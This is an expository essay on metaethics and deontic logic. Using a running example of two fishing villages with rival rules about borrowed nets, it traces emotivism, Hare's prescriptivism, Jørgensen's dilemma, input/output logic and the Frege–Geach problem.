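Suppose that in a second village people may keep any tool its owner is not using. They believe that an idle net rots. The first villagers know that a dry net lasts for years, and they think it wrong to keep what one has borrowed. The villagers could settle their disagreement about rotting, which is a disagreement in belief, by hanging up a net and waiting. The second village might then come to favour returning nets, which would end the argument. But its people might accept the result and still admire those who take what others leave idle. Stevenson thought that differences of temperament, early training or social position could cause people's attitudes to differ in this way even if they shared every scientific truth. He considered it useful to assume that shared beliefs will always lead to shared attitudes, because the assumption keeps people looking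 for evidence, but he saw no good grounds for believing it.

Stevenson also explained why such villages come to differ. People influence one another through praise and blame, and those they influence do the same to others, so attitudes within a community grow alike, but little of this influence crosses the bay. The explanation is plausible, but it would work equally well if one of the two codes were true, since false beliefs spread in the same way.

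It is less clear that the villages disagree in Stevenson's sense. If neither cares what the other does, each is content to leave the other's attitudes alone, and the definition does not apply. Their attitudes may not even conflict, since the first villagers can want people on their side of the bay to return nets while the second want people on the other side to keep them, and both can get what they want. The two codes conflict only if at least one village has an attitude to what people do on both sides. So a villager who calls the other code mistaken must disapprove of people living by it across the bay and invite his hearers to disapprove too.

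On Stevenson's account, a consideration is relevant whenever it is likely to change someone's attitude, so among superstitious people a rumour that kept nets are cursed is as relevant as the owner's hunger. Stevenson would probably reply as he did when discussing a munitions maker who calls war good. He said that he was describing how people use the word "good", and that on another occasion he would gladly join in condemning the man. That is fair, but it means the only difference between a good moral argument and an effective one is that somebody approves of the good one.

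### Hare's prescriptivism

According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the Oxford philosopher R. M. Hare objected that Stevenson had mistaken the effects of moral language for its meaning and so made it irrational, since no rules of logic govern effects. A mother can tell her son to return the net and fail to get him to do it, or get him to do it with a bribe without telling him to. In *The Language of Morals* (1952) Hare argued that moral judgements are prescriptions. People use them to say what to do, and can reason about them whether or not anyone obeys.

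Hare began by dividing sentences into two parts, much as Searle later did. "You will return the net" becomes "Your returning the net, yes", and "Return the net!" becomes "Your returning the net, please". The shared part is the phrastic, from a Greek word for pointing something out, and the "yes" or "please" is the neustic, from a word for nodding assent. Someone who sincerely assents to the first sentence believes something, while someone who sincerely assents to the second, when it is addressed to them, does what it says when the occasion comes, if they can. Hare placed words such as "not" and "all" in the phrastic, which is why he thought that commands could contradict and follow from one another, a claim that needs a logic of its own.

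Hare held that moral judgements entail commands, though they are not simply commands themselves. If a villager judges "I ought to return the net" and means it as a value judgement, he must also assent to "Let me return the net". Hare made this true by definition, because he used this assent as the test of whether someone is making a value judgement. A person who fails the test may only be stating a fact, either that his society expects him to return the net or that he feels uneasy about keeping it.

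The entailment gave Hare an argument for the usual reading of Hume's remarks on "is" and "ought":

1. No command follows validly from premises that do not include at least one command.
2. Every moral judgement, used as a value judgement, entails a command.
3. If purely factual premises entailed a moral judgement, they would also entail the command that follows from it.
4. So purely factual premises never entail a moral judgement.

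"Command" has to cover moral judgements in the first premise and prescriptions that people address to themselves in the second. The argument is valid, but a cognitivist need not accept the second premise. She can say that the villager believes something, and that whether he resolves to act on it is a separate question.

Hare also distinguished the evaluative meaning of "good" from its descriptive meaning. To call a strawberry good is to commend it. Where people agree on what they want from strawberries, calling one good also tells them that it is, for example, sweet and juicy. But if "good strawberry" meant "sweet, juicy strawberry", nobody could commend strawberries for being sweet and juicy by calling them good. Hare considered the evaluative meaning primary because it stays the same whether people are talking about strawberries, boats or neighbours, while the descriptive meaning changes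 with the subject and the speaker's standards.

### The missionary and the cannibals

Hare's most famous example applies this distinction to two communities. A missionary lands on an island of cannibals with a grammar book that gives him their word for "good". The islanders use it, as English speakers use "good", as their most general term of commendation. The missionary calls people good who are meek and gentle. The islanders find this very odd, because they call people good who are bold and collect more scalps than average. But each side understands that the other is commending the people it calls good.

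Suppose instead that "good" worked like "red" and described a quality, but a different one in each community. The missionary would mean something like "gentle", and the islanders something like "having many scalps". If he said that a gentle man was good and they denied it, both sides could be right. They would not be disagreeing, because he would be saying only that the man was gentle, and they would be saying only that he did not have many scalps. Hare thought it obvious that they do disagree. He concluded that "good" must have the same meaning for both sides, and that its shared meaning must be to commend, since the qualities they commend have nothing in common.

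Hare then imagined that the islanders convert and come to call the same people "good" as the missionary does. After a generation or two, they may think that "good" just means "doing what the Sermon on the Mount says", and forget that they once used it to commend people. They could then agree that somebody is good without thinking that this has any bearing on how they should live.

Hare's example of the missionary and the islanders works well against any theory on which a community's own standards fix what its moral words mean, but less well against realism. Two peoples can mean the same thing by "poisonous" and apply it to entirely different plants, because at least one of them is wrong about which plants are poisonous. A realist can describe the missionary and the islanders in the same way. The realist must still explain what makes both words stand for the same property, and Hare's explanation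 is simpler, but the disagreement alone does not show which view is right.

When Hare's missionary calls the islanders' code mistaken, he rejects their standards and prescribes different conduct for both them and himself. Hare did allow that moral sentences can be true or false with respect to their descriptive meaning. By the islanders' standards, "He is a good man" is true of a champion collector of scalps. The missionary can grant this because he disputes the standards, not how many scalps the man has collected.

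### Why a prescription must be general

The missionary's judgement applies to the islanders because of what Hare called universalizability. Anyone who makes a moral judgement about one case must make the same judgement about every relevantly similar case, whoever is involved. This supplies what was missing from Stevenson's account of the two villages. A villager who says that a borrower ought to return his net also prescribes this for borrowers across the bay, unless he can point to a relevant difference. For example, people there might lend nets on the understanding that idle ones change hands.

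In *Freedom and Reason* (1963) Hare used the requirement to show how people could argue about morals without any moral facts. In his example, A owes money to B, B owes money to C, and the law lets creditors have their debtors put in prison. B wants to do this to A, and asks himself whether he can say that he *ought* to. If he says so, he must accept that C ought to have him put in prison too, and so assent to "Let C put me in prison". He is unwilling to do that, so he has to give up the judgement about A. He has found that he cannot sincerely make it, given what he wants and what he can imagine happening to himself, though nobody has shown him that it is false.

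### Objections to Hare

People often do what they think they ought not to do. But if sincerely assenting to "I ought to return the net" commits a villager to returning it whenever he can, it seems he cannot believe that he ought to return it and still keep it out of laziness. Hare replied that in such cases the villager either cannot bring himself to act, like someone in the grip of a passion, or is not using "ought" with its full force. He may be making an exception for himself, or mean only that others expect him to return it. Some cases are surely like this. But a man may put off returning a net all winter, though he could have walked over any evening, and feel ashamed because he thinks the rule applies to him as much as to anyone. Insisting that he was either powerless or insincere protects the definition from the evidence. It is more plausible that moral judgements normally incline people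 to act, but a cognitivist can say that too, provided that most people want to avoid doing wrong.

A second difficulty for the argument about debts is that B might be so devoted to the sanctity of debts that he would willingly go to prison for his own. Hare's example of such a fanatic was a Nazi who sincerely wants to be killed if he turns out to be a Jew. Hare admitted in 1963 that his argument could not move this man, but thought that very few people would hold to such an ideal if they fully imagined being its victim. In *Moral Thinking* (1981) he tried to answer the fanatic by arguing that to know fully what it is like to be the victim, one must come to want, just as strongly as the victim does, not to suffer if one were in his place. The fanatic would then have to weigh his ideal against the desires of all his victims, which would almost always outweigh it. But it seems possible to know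 exactly how much another person minds something without acquiring a matching wish. If the fanatic does so, Hare can prescribe against his code and condemn him, but cannot point to any mistake in the code.

Philippa Foot objected in *Moral Beliefs* (1958) that Hare and the emotivists placed no limits on what a moral principle could be about. On their view, an eccentric could call a man good because he clasped and unclasped his hands, and never turned north-north-east after turning south-south-west. Foot thought that this made no sense without a special background. If a village had a rule about clasping hands, a visitor would look for its purpose, such as praying or signalling to boats in fog. If the villagers answered that it had no purpose and that clasping one's hands was simply right, he would doubt that he had translated "right" correctly. Foot argued that moral judgements have to be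 connected with human good and harm, and that people cannot simply choose what to count as harm.

Hare answered in his lecture *Descriptivism* (1963) that we find the eccentric hard to understand because we cannot imagine why anyone would care about such things. Given what human beings are like, hardly anyone does. But we do understand what the eccentric is claiming, just as the islanders understood the missionary. This answer works better for single judgements than for whole codes. If none of a people's supposed moral rules had anything to do with anyone's good or harm, a visitor who discovered this would have little reason to call them moral rules rather than etiquette or a game.

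If Foot is right, facts about human life limit what can be a moral code, and the descriptive meaning of moral words can vary only within limits. But this does not show that only one code is correct. The rule about returning nets protects their owners, and the rule across the bay helps people who have no nets. Both rules concern human good and harm, so both pass Foot's test, and the villagers still have to decide between them.

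## How rules can have a logic without being true or false, 1937 to today

Hare's account of moral argument needs one prescription to follow from another, or to contradict it. Logic as textbooks usually define it seems to rule this out, because it explains both relations in terms of truth. The Danish philosopher Jørgen Jørgensen set out the difficulty in 1937, fifteen years before Hare's first book. In the village it affects arguments like this one:

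*Return what you borrow! You have borrowed this net. So return this net!*

The argument looks valid, but the following three claims cannot all be true:

1. In a valid argument the conclusion cannot be false if the premises are true, so only things with truth values can be premises or conclusions.
2. Commands are neither true nor false.
3. Some arguments with commands as premises and conclusions are valid, and the one about the net is an example.

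Hilpinen (2006), in *Norms, Normative Utterances, and Normative Propositions*, quotes Jørgensen's example, in which "Love your neighbor" follows from "Love your neighbor as yourself" and "Love yourself". Jørgensen thought this conclusion was as inescapable as that of any ordinary syllogism. The Danish legal philosopher Alf Ross (not W. D. Ross, who wrote about prima facie duties) named the problem Jørgensen's dilemma.

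When Hägerström rejected practical inference in 1917, he in effect denied that such arguments are valid. That is hard to accept, because it means a villager could endorse the rule, admit that he borrowed the net and still refuse to accept that he is to return it, without making any mistake in reasoning. The argument about the net is just as compelling when a parent shouts the rule as a plain command, and hardly anyone thinks that plain commands are true. So a cognitivist who says that moral rules must be true or false because people reason with them has only weak evidence for this. Most of the philosophers who worked on the dilemma have instead tried to make validity depend less on truth.

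### Satisfaction in place of truth

Jørgensen saw two ways to do this. One was to widen the notion of validity, so that an argument could preserve something other than truth. In 1939, Albert Hofstadter and J. C. C. McKinsey proposed that it could preserve satisfaction. A command is satisfied if what it commands is the case, and a command follows from others if it must be satisfied whenever they are.

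The other way, which Jørgensen preferred and took from Walter Dubislav, was to pair every command with a statement and apply logic to the statements. Jørgensen split "Close the door!" into an imperative factor and an indicative factor, and applied logic only to the indicative one. Hare later split sentences into neustic and phrastic in much the same way. On this view, the argument about the net is valid because the corresponding argument in statements is valid: "You return whatever you borrow. You have borrowed this net. So you return this net."

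Both methods give the right result here, but they make too many arguments valid once factual premises are allowed, as they are in the argument about the net. "You are keeping this net" entails itself, so "You are keeping this net. So keep it!" is valid by both methods. We could require, as Hare did, that at least one premise be a command, but adding an unrelated command such as "Close the door!" would meet that requirement, and the argument would still be valid by both methods.

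In 1941 Alf Ross raised a different objection, which philosophers call Ross's paradox:

*Post the letter! So post the letter or burn it!*

"He posts the letter" entails "He posts the letter or burns it". Similarly, anyone who satisfies the command "Post the letter!" also satisfies "Post the letter or burn it!" But the second command seems to offer a choice, and a servant who burns the letter satisfies it. The same reasoning leads from "Return the net!" to "Return the net or burn it!"

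A defender of satisfaction can reply that the new command does not cancel the old one. A borrower who burns the net still disobeys "Return the net!" The weaker command sounds like an offer because a speaker who wanted the net back would have no reason to give it. Similarly, someone who knows the net is in the boat but says it is in the boat or on the beach misleads his hearer, though what he says is true. This reply removes much of the paradox, but Ross had a point. The servant who burned the letter has satisfied a command that supposedly follows from his master's, but he has done nothing his master wanted. Satisfaction depends on whether people have done what a command describes, but we usually want to know which commands they are under.

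### Validity as being in force

Ross therefore suggested that an argument with commands should preserve their "validity", meaning that they are in force. Sievers (2016), in *Playing with Philosophical Puzzles*, reports one version, in which a command is valid when a certain person is in a certain psychological state. This blocks the paradox, because a master can want his letter posted without wanting it to be posted or burned. But it also blocks the argument about the net. The village elders may want people to return what they borrow without ever having heard of this net, so the rule can be valid when the conclusion is not.

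The Austrian legal theorist Hans Kelsen explained validity by authority instead. He called a norm valid if it exists in a system of norms and binds the people it addresses, a different sense of "valid" from the one used for arguments. A norm gets its validity from a higher norm that authorises someone to issue it. A highwayman can demand money as firmly as a tax collector, but no higher norm authorises him to. A judge's ruling depends on a statute, and the statute depends on a constitution. At the top is a "basic norm" that lawyers merely presuppose.

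Kelsen addressed Jørgensen's dilemma in his *General Theory of Norms* (1979). He held that a norm and a statement can share a content, such as a borrower's returning a net, that is in itself neither true nor binding. He called this content the modally indifferent substrate. According to Sievers, he thought people find arguments with norms inescapable because they attend only to this content. The norm for the particular case is not in force until someone with the authority lays it down, as a judge does in court.

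Sievers objects that morality has no judges. People apply general moral norms to their own cases, so on Kelsen's account the conclusion of a moral argument would never bind anyone. The objection seems right, because the rule requires a villager who has borrowed a net to return it even if no one has issued a ruling.

Even where Kelsen's account works, validity in his sense is a poor substitute for correctness. In one of his examples, a father tells his son to love an enemy. The boy asks why he should, and the father says that Jesus commanded it. When the boy asks why anyone should obey Jesus, the only answer left is that Christians presuppose that one should. The people across the bay can presuppose something else, and their code will then be valid in the same sense.

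### Norms and statements about norms

The Finnish philosopher G. H. von Wright published a formal logic of norms in 1951, but he soon came to think he had been wrong to treat norms as propositions. In *Norms Language and Truth*, a chapter of his *Norm and Action* (1963), he distinguished laying down a norm from stating that one exists. For example, "You may park your car in front of my house" can either give permission or report that permission exists.

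Von Wright says that prescriptions, meaning commands, permissions and prohibitions that somebody gives to somebody, lack truth values, and he is inclined to say the same of the rules of chess. But he expressly declines to discuss whether moral norms are true or false, so his conclusion is narrower than people sometimes suppose. He doubts that moral norms are prescriptions at all, since unless God gave the moral law it is hard to say who did. He also criticises Hare on this point, arguing that "Keep your word!" is a command people use for moral purposes but is hardly the same thing as the principle that promises ought to be kept.

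The distinction suggests a simple way out of Jørgensen's dilemma, since people could reason with norm statements, which have truth values, instead of the norms themselves. The Argentine philosophers Carlos Alchourrón and Eugenio Bulygin objected that the logic of norm statements differs from that of norms. As Hilpinen explains, they pointed out that a legislator can issue two incompatible norms. The statement that the law requires an act and the statement that the law forbids it are then both true, so they do not contradict each other, although the norms conflict.

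In *Deontic Logic*, another chapter of *Norm and Action*, von Wright calls explaining what it is for norms to conflict a more serious problem than any of the technicalities. If one man orders a servant to open a window and another orders him to leave it closed, the servant cannot obey both, yet both orders exist. A single man could also drive someone forward with a whip while holding him back with a rope, though we would think the man mad. Von Wright concludes that logic "by itself" cannot show that commands contradict each other, and that they do so only if they come from one authority, whose will we expect to be coherent.

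This explanation doesn't fit a village well. A village's code may have developed over generations without anyone issuing it, so there may be no single will that conflicting rules could divide. The villagers still have a practical reason to remove a conflict, because nobody can obey both rules.

In *The Expressive Conception of Norms* (1981), Alchourrón and Bulygin traced such difficulties to two ideas of what a norm is. On the expressive conception, a norm is an act of commanding, and lies in what Searle called the force of an utterance, not in the proposition. Acts do not entail one another, so there is no logic of norms, only a logic of statements about them. On what they called the hyletic conception, a norm is a prescriptive content, something like a proposition, that exists independently of anyone's use of it. Contents can entail one another even if nobody notices. But defenders of this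 conception have to explain what these contents are, and why they lack truth values when they are otherwise so similar to propositions.

Hilpinen combines the two ideas. When an authority says "You are hereby required to close the door", the utterance expresses the proposition that the hearer is required to close the door, and makes it true. An onlooker who reports the requirement asserts the same proposition. Norms and reports then share one logic, and Jørgensen's dilemma disappears. The account has difficulty when an authority both requires and forbids the same act, since each utterance is supposed to make its own content true. The truth involved is also modest. If the elders' saying so makes it true that villagers must return nets, an equally solemn announcement across the bay makes it true that people there may keep them.

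Alchourrón and Antonio Martino proposed dispensing with truth altogether, treating logical consequence as basic and defining "ought" by rules for introducing and eliminating it in arguments. *Lógica deóntica y verdad* (2006) objects that nothing connects their formulas with ordinary talk about norms. It calls Jørgensen's dilemma a pseudoproblem, on the grounds that a logic of norms needs only some admissible interpretation on which norms have truth values. That may be enough for a logician, but the existence of such an interpretation does not show that the village's rules really are true or false.

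### What a code permits by saying nothing

We cannot work out what a code permits from its commands and prohibitions alone, a point that Paul Boghossian has used against relativists who treat codes as sets of commands. In *The Analysis of Norms*, also from *Norm and Action*, von Wright argues that an act is not permitted merely because a code does not forbid it. People keep inventing new things to do, and nobody could have considered whether to permit drunkenness, for example, before there was alcohol.

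Suppose someone brings lamps to the village so that people can fish at night. The code does not forbid night fishing, so in von Wright's terms it *weakly* permits it. A code *strongly* permits an act only if it contains or entails a norm that permits the act, for instance because the villagers have discussed night fishing and decided to allow it. Strong permission comes in degrees. The villagers may merely tolerate night fishing, or they may also forbid anyone to obstruct it, or even order someone to supply the lamps.

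A code has a gap when it neither permits nor forbids an act. Kelsen had argued that a legal system cannot have gaps, since the law leaves people free to do whatever it does not prohibit. Von Wright replied that if this freedom is more than weak permission, the mere absence of a prohibition, it needs a norm of its own: "Whatever is not forbidden is permitted." A code may or may not include such a norm. The opposite norm, forbidding every act and every omission that the code does not permit, would be absurd. When the first lamp arrived, a fishing code with this norm would forbid both fishing by it and not fishing by it.

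Gaps of this kind are in the rules people have made. A realist could hold that night fishing was wrong from the first evening, perhaps because it would empty the bay, whatever rules, if any, the code contained about lamps.

### The village's code in input/output logic

In *Input/Output Logics* (2000), Makinson and van der Torre offered a logic that never treats a rule as true or false. In their overview *What is Input/Output Logic?* (2007), they note that logicians went on attaching "not" and "or" to norms as if norms were true or false, although philosophers widely agreed that they are neither.

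In their system a rule is a pair consisting of a condition and a requirement. The village's code becomes a set of three pairs:

- (he has borrowed the net, he returns it)
- (she is a guest, nobody strikes her)
- (the season is bad, the villagers share the catch)

Each half of a pair is an ordinary sentence, which may be true or false. The pair itself is neither, much as a row in a table of fares is neither. To find out what the code requires, we go through three steps:

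1. Take the facts and add everything that follows from them logically.
2. Find each pair whose condition is now on the list, and collect its requirement.
3. Add everything that follows logically from the requirements.

If A is the set of facts, G is the code and Cn stands for "everything that follows logically from", the result is out(G, A) = Cn(G(Cn(A))).

| Facts going in | Rules that apply | Obligations coming out |
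|---|---|---|
| He has borrowed the net | Borrowing | He returns it |
| He has borrowed the net, and the season is bad | Borrowing, sharing | He returns it, and the villagers share the catch |
| She is a guest | Guests | Nobody strikes her |
| The season is good | None | Nothing of substance |

The argument about the net now works without a true rule. The norm statement that the code requires him to return the net is true because "he returns it" is in the output. "He is keeping the net" can be an input without becoming an obligation, which avoids the mistake that undermined the appeal to satisfaction.

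However, Ross's paradox comes back in the third step, because "he returns the net or burns it" follows from "he returns the net". This is harmless if we read the output as a list of what will be true if he does everything required of him, not as a list of options.

People who use the logic also have to make some choices, such as whether one obligation can trigger another. Suppose the villagers add the rule that anyone who returns a net must mend it first, and a borrower has not yet returned a torn net. In the simplest system, nothing requires him to mend it, because he is obliged to return the net but hasn't done so. In a stronger system, obligations can be treated as facts when other rules are applied, so he must mend it too. The villagers would have to say which result they meant. Makinson and van der Torre define both systems, but they call the rule that allows obligations to be reused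 in this way questionable.

Weak permission is easy to add. The code weakly permits an act in given circumstances if the output does not include omitting that act. Strong permission needs a separate list of things the code expressly permits, and Makinson and van der Torre show two ways to extend that list. One is for a citizen asking whether some item on the list covers what he wants to do, and the other is for a legislator asking whether a new prohibition would take back something already on the list. For example, if the village expressly permits guests to fish from the beach, it cannot consistently forbid them to set foot there.

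### Rules that conflict and rules that people break

The villager described earlier owes his neighbour a basket of dried fish and has nothing else to share in a bad season. The input facts are that he has borrowed the basket, that the season is bad and that he cannot both return the basket and share it. The output obligations are to return it and to share it, and he cannot meet both.

In such cases, Makinson and van der Torre look for the largest sets of rules whose output is consistent with the facts. Here there are two: one drops the rule about sharing and yields "he returns the basket", while the other drops the rule about borrowing and yields "he shares it". We can choose between them or keep only what they have in common, which is that he returns the basket or shares it. Unlike the order to post a letter or burn it, this obligation is useful, since it rules out eating the fish himself.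 But the logic does not determine which of the two he should do, because the pairs contain no weights, and W. D. Ross thought that people have to weigh such considerations.

A worse conflict arises if the village also adopts the rule "In a bad season, do not return what you have borrowed." The code still works in a good season, but in a bad one its output includes both that the borrower returns the net and that he does not. Everything follows from a contradiction, so in the unrestricted system every act becomes obligatory.

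The method also applies to people who have already broken a rule. Suppose the code says that nobody may strike a guest and that anyone who does must pay her compensation, and a villager has struck one. The output includes both that nobody strikes her and that he pays. *Reasoning in Non-Probabilistic Uncertainty* (Besold, d'Avila Garcez and colleagues, 2017) describes a violation as this kind of mismatch between input and output. The blow doesn't refute the rule, whereas a single tiger without stripes would refute the claim that every tiger has them. To find out what the villager should do now, we set aside the rule he has broken, and the duty to pay remains.

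The results of this procedure can depend on how a code is divided into rules, even when its content stays the same. Makinson and van der Torre illustrate this with regulations for a cottage. The first rule is that there must be neither a fence nor a dog. The second is that if there is a dog, there must be a fence and a warning sign. If there is a dog, the procedure drops the first rule and requires the fence and the sign. But if we split the first rule into "no fence" and "no dog", there are again two largest sets, and one of them requires that there be no fence. Makinson and van der Torre leave open whether this is a virtue or a vice. For an unwritten code like the village's it looks like a vice, because nobody can say whether a custom against fences and dogs is one rule or two.

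### Norms as constraints

In *Modeling Deontic Modal Logic in ASP* (2025), the computer scientists Gupta, Rajasekharan and colleagues take another approach to the dilemma. They use answer set programming, in which a programmer writes down rules and constraints and a computer searches for the situations that fit them all. They represent an obligation as a constraint, so the rule about borrowing excludes every situation in which someone has borrowed a net and the program cannot establish that he returns it. The real world may be one of the excluded situations, since people break rules.

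On this view, Ross's paradox is much less of a problem. A rule that excludes every situation in which the borrower doesn't return the net already excludes those in which he neither returns nor burns it. Adding "return it or burn it" therefore changes nothing, and burning the net without returning it is still excluded.

Gupta and colleagues say that treating norms as constraints resolves Jørgensen's dilemma. But they still call an obligation true in a world when what it requires holds in every world "accessible" from that one, and the constraints determine which worlds are accessible. If the village's rules supply the constraints, "He is obliged to return the net" is another norm statement, because it is true relative to those rules and could be false relative to others.

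### What the logic leaves undecided

Makinson and van der Torre call logic the "secretarial assistant" of a code. Logic helps prepare the facts that go in and unpack the obligations that come out, but it does not determine what the rules should be. It would work equally well for a code that told villagers to strike every guest. Consistency is also a weak test of a code, since that one could be perfectly consistent while a humane code might produce conflicting obligations when times are hard.

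None of this shows that moral rules lack truth values. A cognitivist can read the pair about borrowing as a record of the moral truth that people who borrow things ought to return them, and use the same three steps. But she can no longer argue that a code must be capable of being true or false because people draw conclusions from it or find it inconsistent, since they could do both with a set of commands.

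She may do better to look at longer sentences. A villager might say, "If keeping the net is wrong, then helping him hide it is wrong too", without saying that keeping the net is wrong. Input/output logic cannot express this sentence, because its pairs cannot be parts of larger ones.

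## Moral words inside longer sentences: the Frege–Geach problem, 1960 to today

People in the village might argue like this:

1. Striking a guest is wrong.
2. If striking a guest is wrong, then getting your brother to strike one is wrong.
3. So getting your brother to strike a guest is wrong.

The argument is valid by modus ponens, the rule that "P" and "If P, then Q" together entail "Q". A villager who asserts line 1 condemns striking guests. Ayer, Stevenson and Hare explained the meaning of "wrong" by what such a speaker does, which is to vent a feeling, invite others to share it or prescribe conduct. But someone who asserts line 2 uses the words "striking a guest is wrong" in the "if" clause without condemning anything. Even a visitor who sees no harm in striking guests can accept line 2 if he thinks that hitting someone and arranging for it are either both wrong or both harmless.

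If the words meant one thing in line 1 and another in line 2, the argument would rest on an ambiguity. Woods (2017), in *The Frege-Geach Problem*, compares this to inferring that Barclays is the shore of a body of water because Barclays is a bank and banks are shores. The village argument is plainly better, so its words must mean the same thing in both lines, and that meaning cannot simply be the act of condemning.

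The British philosopher Peter Geach first made this point in *Ascriptivism* (1960). His targets included Oxford philosophers who held that to call an act voluntary is to hold someone responsible for it, not to describe it. According to Duarte d'Almeida's *Geach and Ascriptivism* (2016), Geach accused them of ignoring the difference between calling a thing "P" and predicating "P" of it. Someone who says "If the blow was voluntary, he owes her compensation" predicates "voluntary" of the blow without calling it voluntary. In *Assertion* (1965), Geach credited the German logician Gottlob Frege with the underlying idea that a thought's content does not depend on whether anyone accepts it. John Searle raised the same objection independently in 1962, and according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, some people find an earlier version in W. D. Ross's work of 1939.

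Frege had used the idea against the theory that a person who says "The net is not in the boat" performs a special act of denying. A person who says "If the net is not in the boat, it is on the beach" uses "not" without denying anything. Frege concluded that "not" is part of what people say rather than part of the act of saying it. Geach drew the same conclusion about "wrong".

### What the cognitivist gets for free

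A cognitivist can easily explain why the village argument is valid. "Striking a guest is wrong" expresses the same proposition in both lines. The speaker asserts it in line 1, and in line 2 she only says what follows if it is true. So the argument is valid for the same reason as one about nets and boats.

The explanation also covers many constructions besides "if". "Striking a guest is wrong" answers the question "Is striking a guest wrong?" and contradicts "Striking a guest is not wrong". A villager can wonder whether striking a guest is wrong, or be glad that it is. Schroeder (2008), in *What is the Frege-Geach Problem?*, observes that people can use "wrong" in every grammatical construction where they can use "green", with the same effects on meaning. This would be a remarkable coincidence if the two words had different kinds of meaning.

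Unlike a moral sentence, a command cannot go in an "if" clause. As Woods points out, "If there's beer in the fridge, get me one" is good English, but "If get me a beer, ..." is not. So Carnap cannot have been right that "Killing is wrong" is just a command phrased as a statement. The logics of commands from the previous section do not solve this problem, because they do not explain what a command would mean after "if".

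All this favours the view that moral sentences have content that can be true or false, but the argument is an inference to the best explanation. A non-cognitivist may be able to identify something, other than a proposition, that stays the same in both lines.

### Hare's comparison with other words

Hare replied in 1970 that everyone faces the same task. "This is not green" is true in different circumstances from "This is green", but "green" means the same in both, because the meaning of "not" fixes how the truth of the longer sentence depends on the truth of the shorter. Similarly, Hare thought, someone who says "This is not good" performs a different speech act from someone who says "This is good", but the meaning of "not" could fix how the one act depends on the other.

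The comparison is not quite exact, because "This is green" still has conditions under which it would be true inside a longer sentence, whereas a speaker who says "If this is good" commends nothing. Schroeder suggests that Hare should identify the meaning of a sentence with the act it is *suited* to perform. "Return the net!" is suited to giving a command even when someone says it as a joke. Similarly, "Striking a guest is wrong" could be suited to condemning in both lines 1 and 2, although the speaker condemns only in line 1.

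This answers Geach's charge that the words must change their meaning. But Hare still had to explain which acts the longer sentences are suited to perform, and not every explanation would work. Schroeder gives the example of a rule on which "not" turns every speech act into a promise to get married before July. Such a rule would be definite, but it would not explain why a sentence and its negation contradict each other.

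Hare suggested that to understand "if" is to understand its place in logic. So a villager understands line 2 if she knows that she may infer line 3 from it once she has accepted line 1. James Dreier's invented word "hiyo" shows why knowing this isn't enough to understand the sentence. Suppose people greet Bob by saying "Bob is hiyo". We know what that sentence is for, and we know how to use modus ponens, but we still don't know what someone would mean by "If Bob is hiyo, then he's in Princeton".

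### Blackburn's attitudes towards attitudes

Later non-cognitivists mostly spoke of states of mind instead of speech acts. Expressivists hold that a moral sentence's meaning is given by the attitude it expresses, so they have to say which attitude each longer sentence expresses. In *Spreading the Word* (1984), Simon Blackburn proposed an account of "if" on which line 2 expresses, roughly, disapproval of a combination of attitudes: disapproving of striking guests but not of getting one's brother to do it.

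Suppose a villager accepts lines 1 and 2 but not line 3. She disapproves of striking guests, does not disapprove of getting her brother to do it, and disapproves of people who combine these attitudes. She therefore disapproves of her own combination of attitudes. Blackburn said she has a "fractured sensibility" and hoped this would explain what is wrong with rejecting the conclusion.

Critics answered that this account explains only a moral fault. The villager has fallen short of her own standards, as she would if she disapproved of striking guests and then struck one. But someone who accepts the premises of a valid argument and rejects its conclusion makes a mistake in logic, which the account leaves unexplained.

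Mark van Roojen turned this complaint into a counterexample in 1996. On Blackburn's account, line 2 expresses the same attitude as the sentence "It is wrong to disapprove of striking guests and not disapprove of getting your brother to do it." So Blackburn must say that line 1 and this sentence entail line 3, just as lines 1 and 2 do. But arguments of this form are not valid. Suppose a tyrant can read minds and will burn the village unless everyone who disapproves of striking guests also disapproves of whistling. A villager could then consistently think that striking guests is wrong, that it is wrong to disapprove of striking guests without disapproving of whistling (because people will die), and that there is nothing wrong with whistling.

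Woods also objects that Blackburn's explanation depends on what people happen to disapprove of. Woods reports feeling no self-loathing at the thought of having inconsistent beliefs, since anyone with many beliefs probably has some that conflict. If people can be equally relaxed about their attitudes, Blackburn has given them no reason to resolve conflicts among them.

In 1988 Blackburn revised his account. On the new version, "Striking a guest is wrong or refusing her food is wrong" commits a speaker to disapproving of at least one of these acts, without settling which. If she then decides that refusing food is acceptable, she is committed to disapproving of striking a guest. This avoids van Roojen's counterexample, because the sentence no longer expresses disapproval of anybody's attitudes. It also handles sentences that are part moral and part factual, since a speaker can commit herself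 to either disapproving of one thing or believing another. But the account also needs an attitude for "Refusing her food is not wrong" to express, and finding one turned out to be the hardest part of the problem.

### Gibbard's pairs of worlds and norms

Allan Gibbard developed a more systematic account in *Wise Choices, Apt Feelings* (1990). Logicians often represent the content of a factual sentence by the set of possible worlds, or complete ways things could be, in which it is true. Gibbard paired each possible world with each complete system of norms, meaning a consistent set of rules that classifies every act as forbidden, permitted or required. The content of a sentence is then the set of pairs at which it holds, and someone who accepts the sentence rules out all the others. (Gibbard's norms concern what it is rational to do and feel, and he explained "wrong" in terms of when guilt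 and resentment are rational. The example below leaves out that step.)

Take two worlds and two systems of norms:

- In the *revenge* world, a guest's family takes revenge on anyone who strikes her, but not on anyone who put him up to it.
- In the *peaceful* world, guests' families never take revenge.
- The *hospitality* norms forbid striking a guest and getting someone else to do it.
- The *caution* norms forbid an act only if somebody would take revenge on the person who does it.

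Combining each world with each system gives four pairs:

| Pair | Line 1: striking a guest is wrong | Line 2: if striking is wrong, getting your brother to do it is wrong | Line 3: getting your brother to do it is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenge, hospitality | Holds | Holds | Holds |
| Peaceful, hospitality | Holds | Holds | Holds |
| Revenge, caution | Holds | Fails | Fails |
| Peaceful, caution | Fails | Holds | Fails |

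Under Gibbard's rule for "if", a conditional holds at a pair when its "if" clause fails there or its "then" clause holds there. So line 2 fails only at the pair of revenge and caution, where the norms forbid the blow, which would bring revenge on the striker, but permit him to send his brother.

A villager who has not made up her mind begins with all four pairs open. She rules out the pair of peaceful and caution when she accepts line 1, and the pair of revenge and caution when she accepts line 2. Line 3 holds at both remaining pairs, so she has already accepted everything it requires. If she denied it, she would rule out those two pairs and have none left, which is what it means for her judgements to be inconsistent. Adding more worlds and norms would not change the result, because by the rule for "if", line 3 holds at any pair where lines 1 and 2 both hold.

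The same method works for mixed sentences. "Her family takes revenge, but getting your brother to strike her is not wrong" holds only at the pair of revenge and caution. One can work out what follows from the sentence without first deciding whether the whole of it expresses a belief or an attitude.

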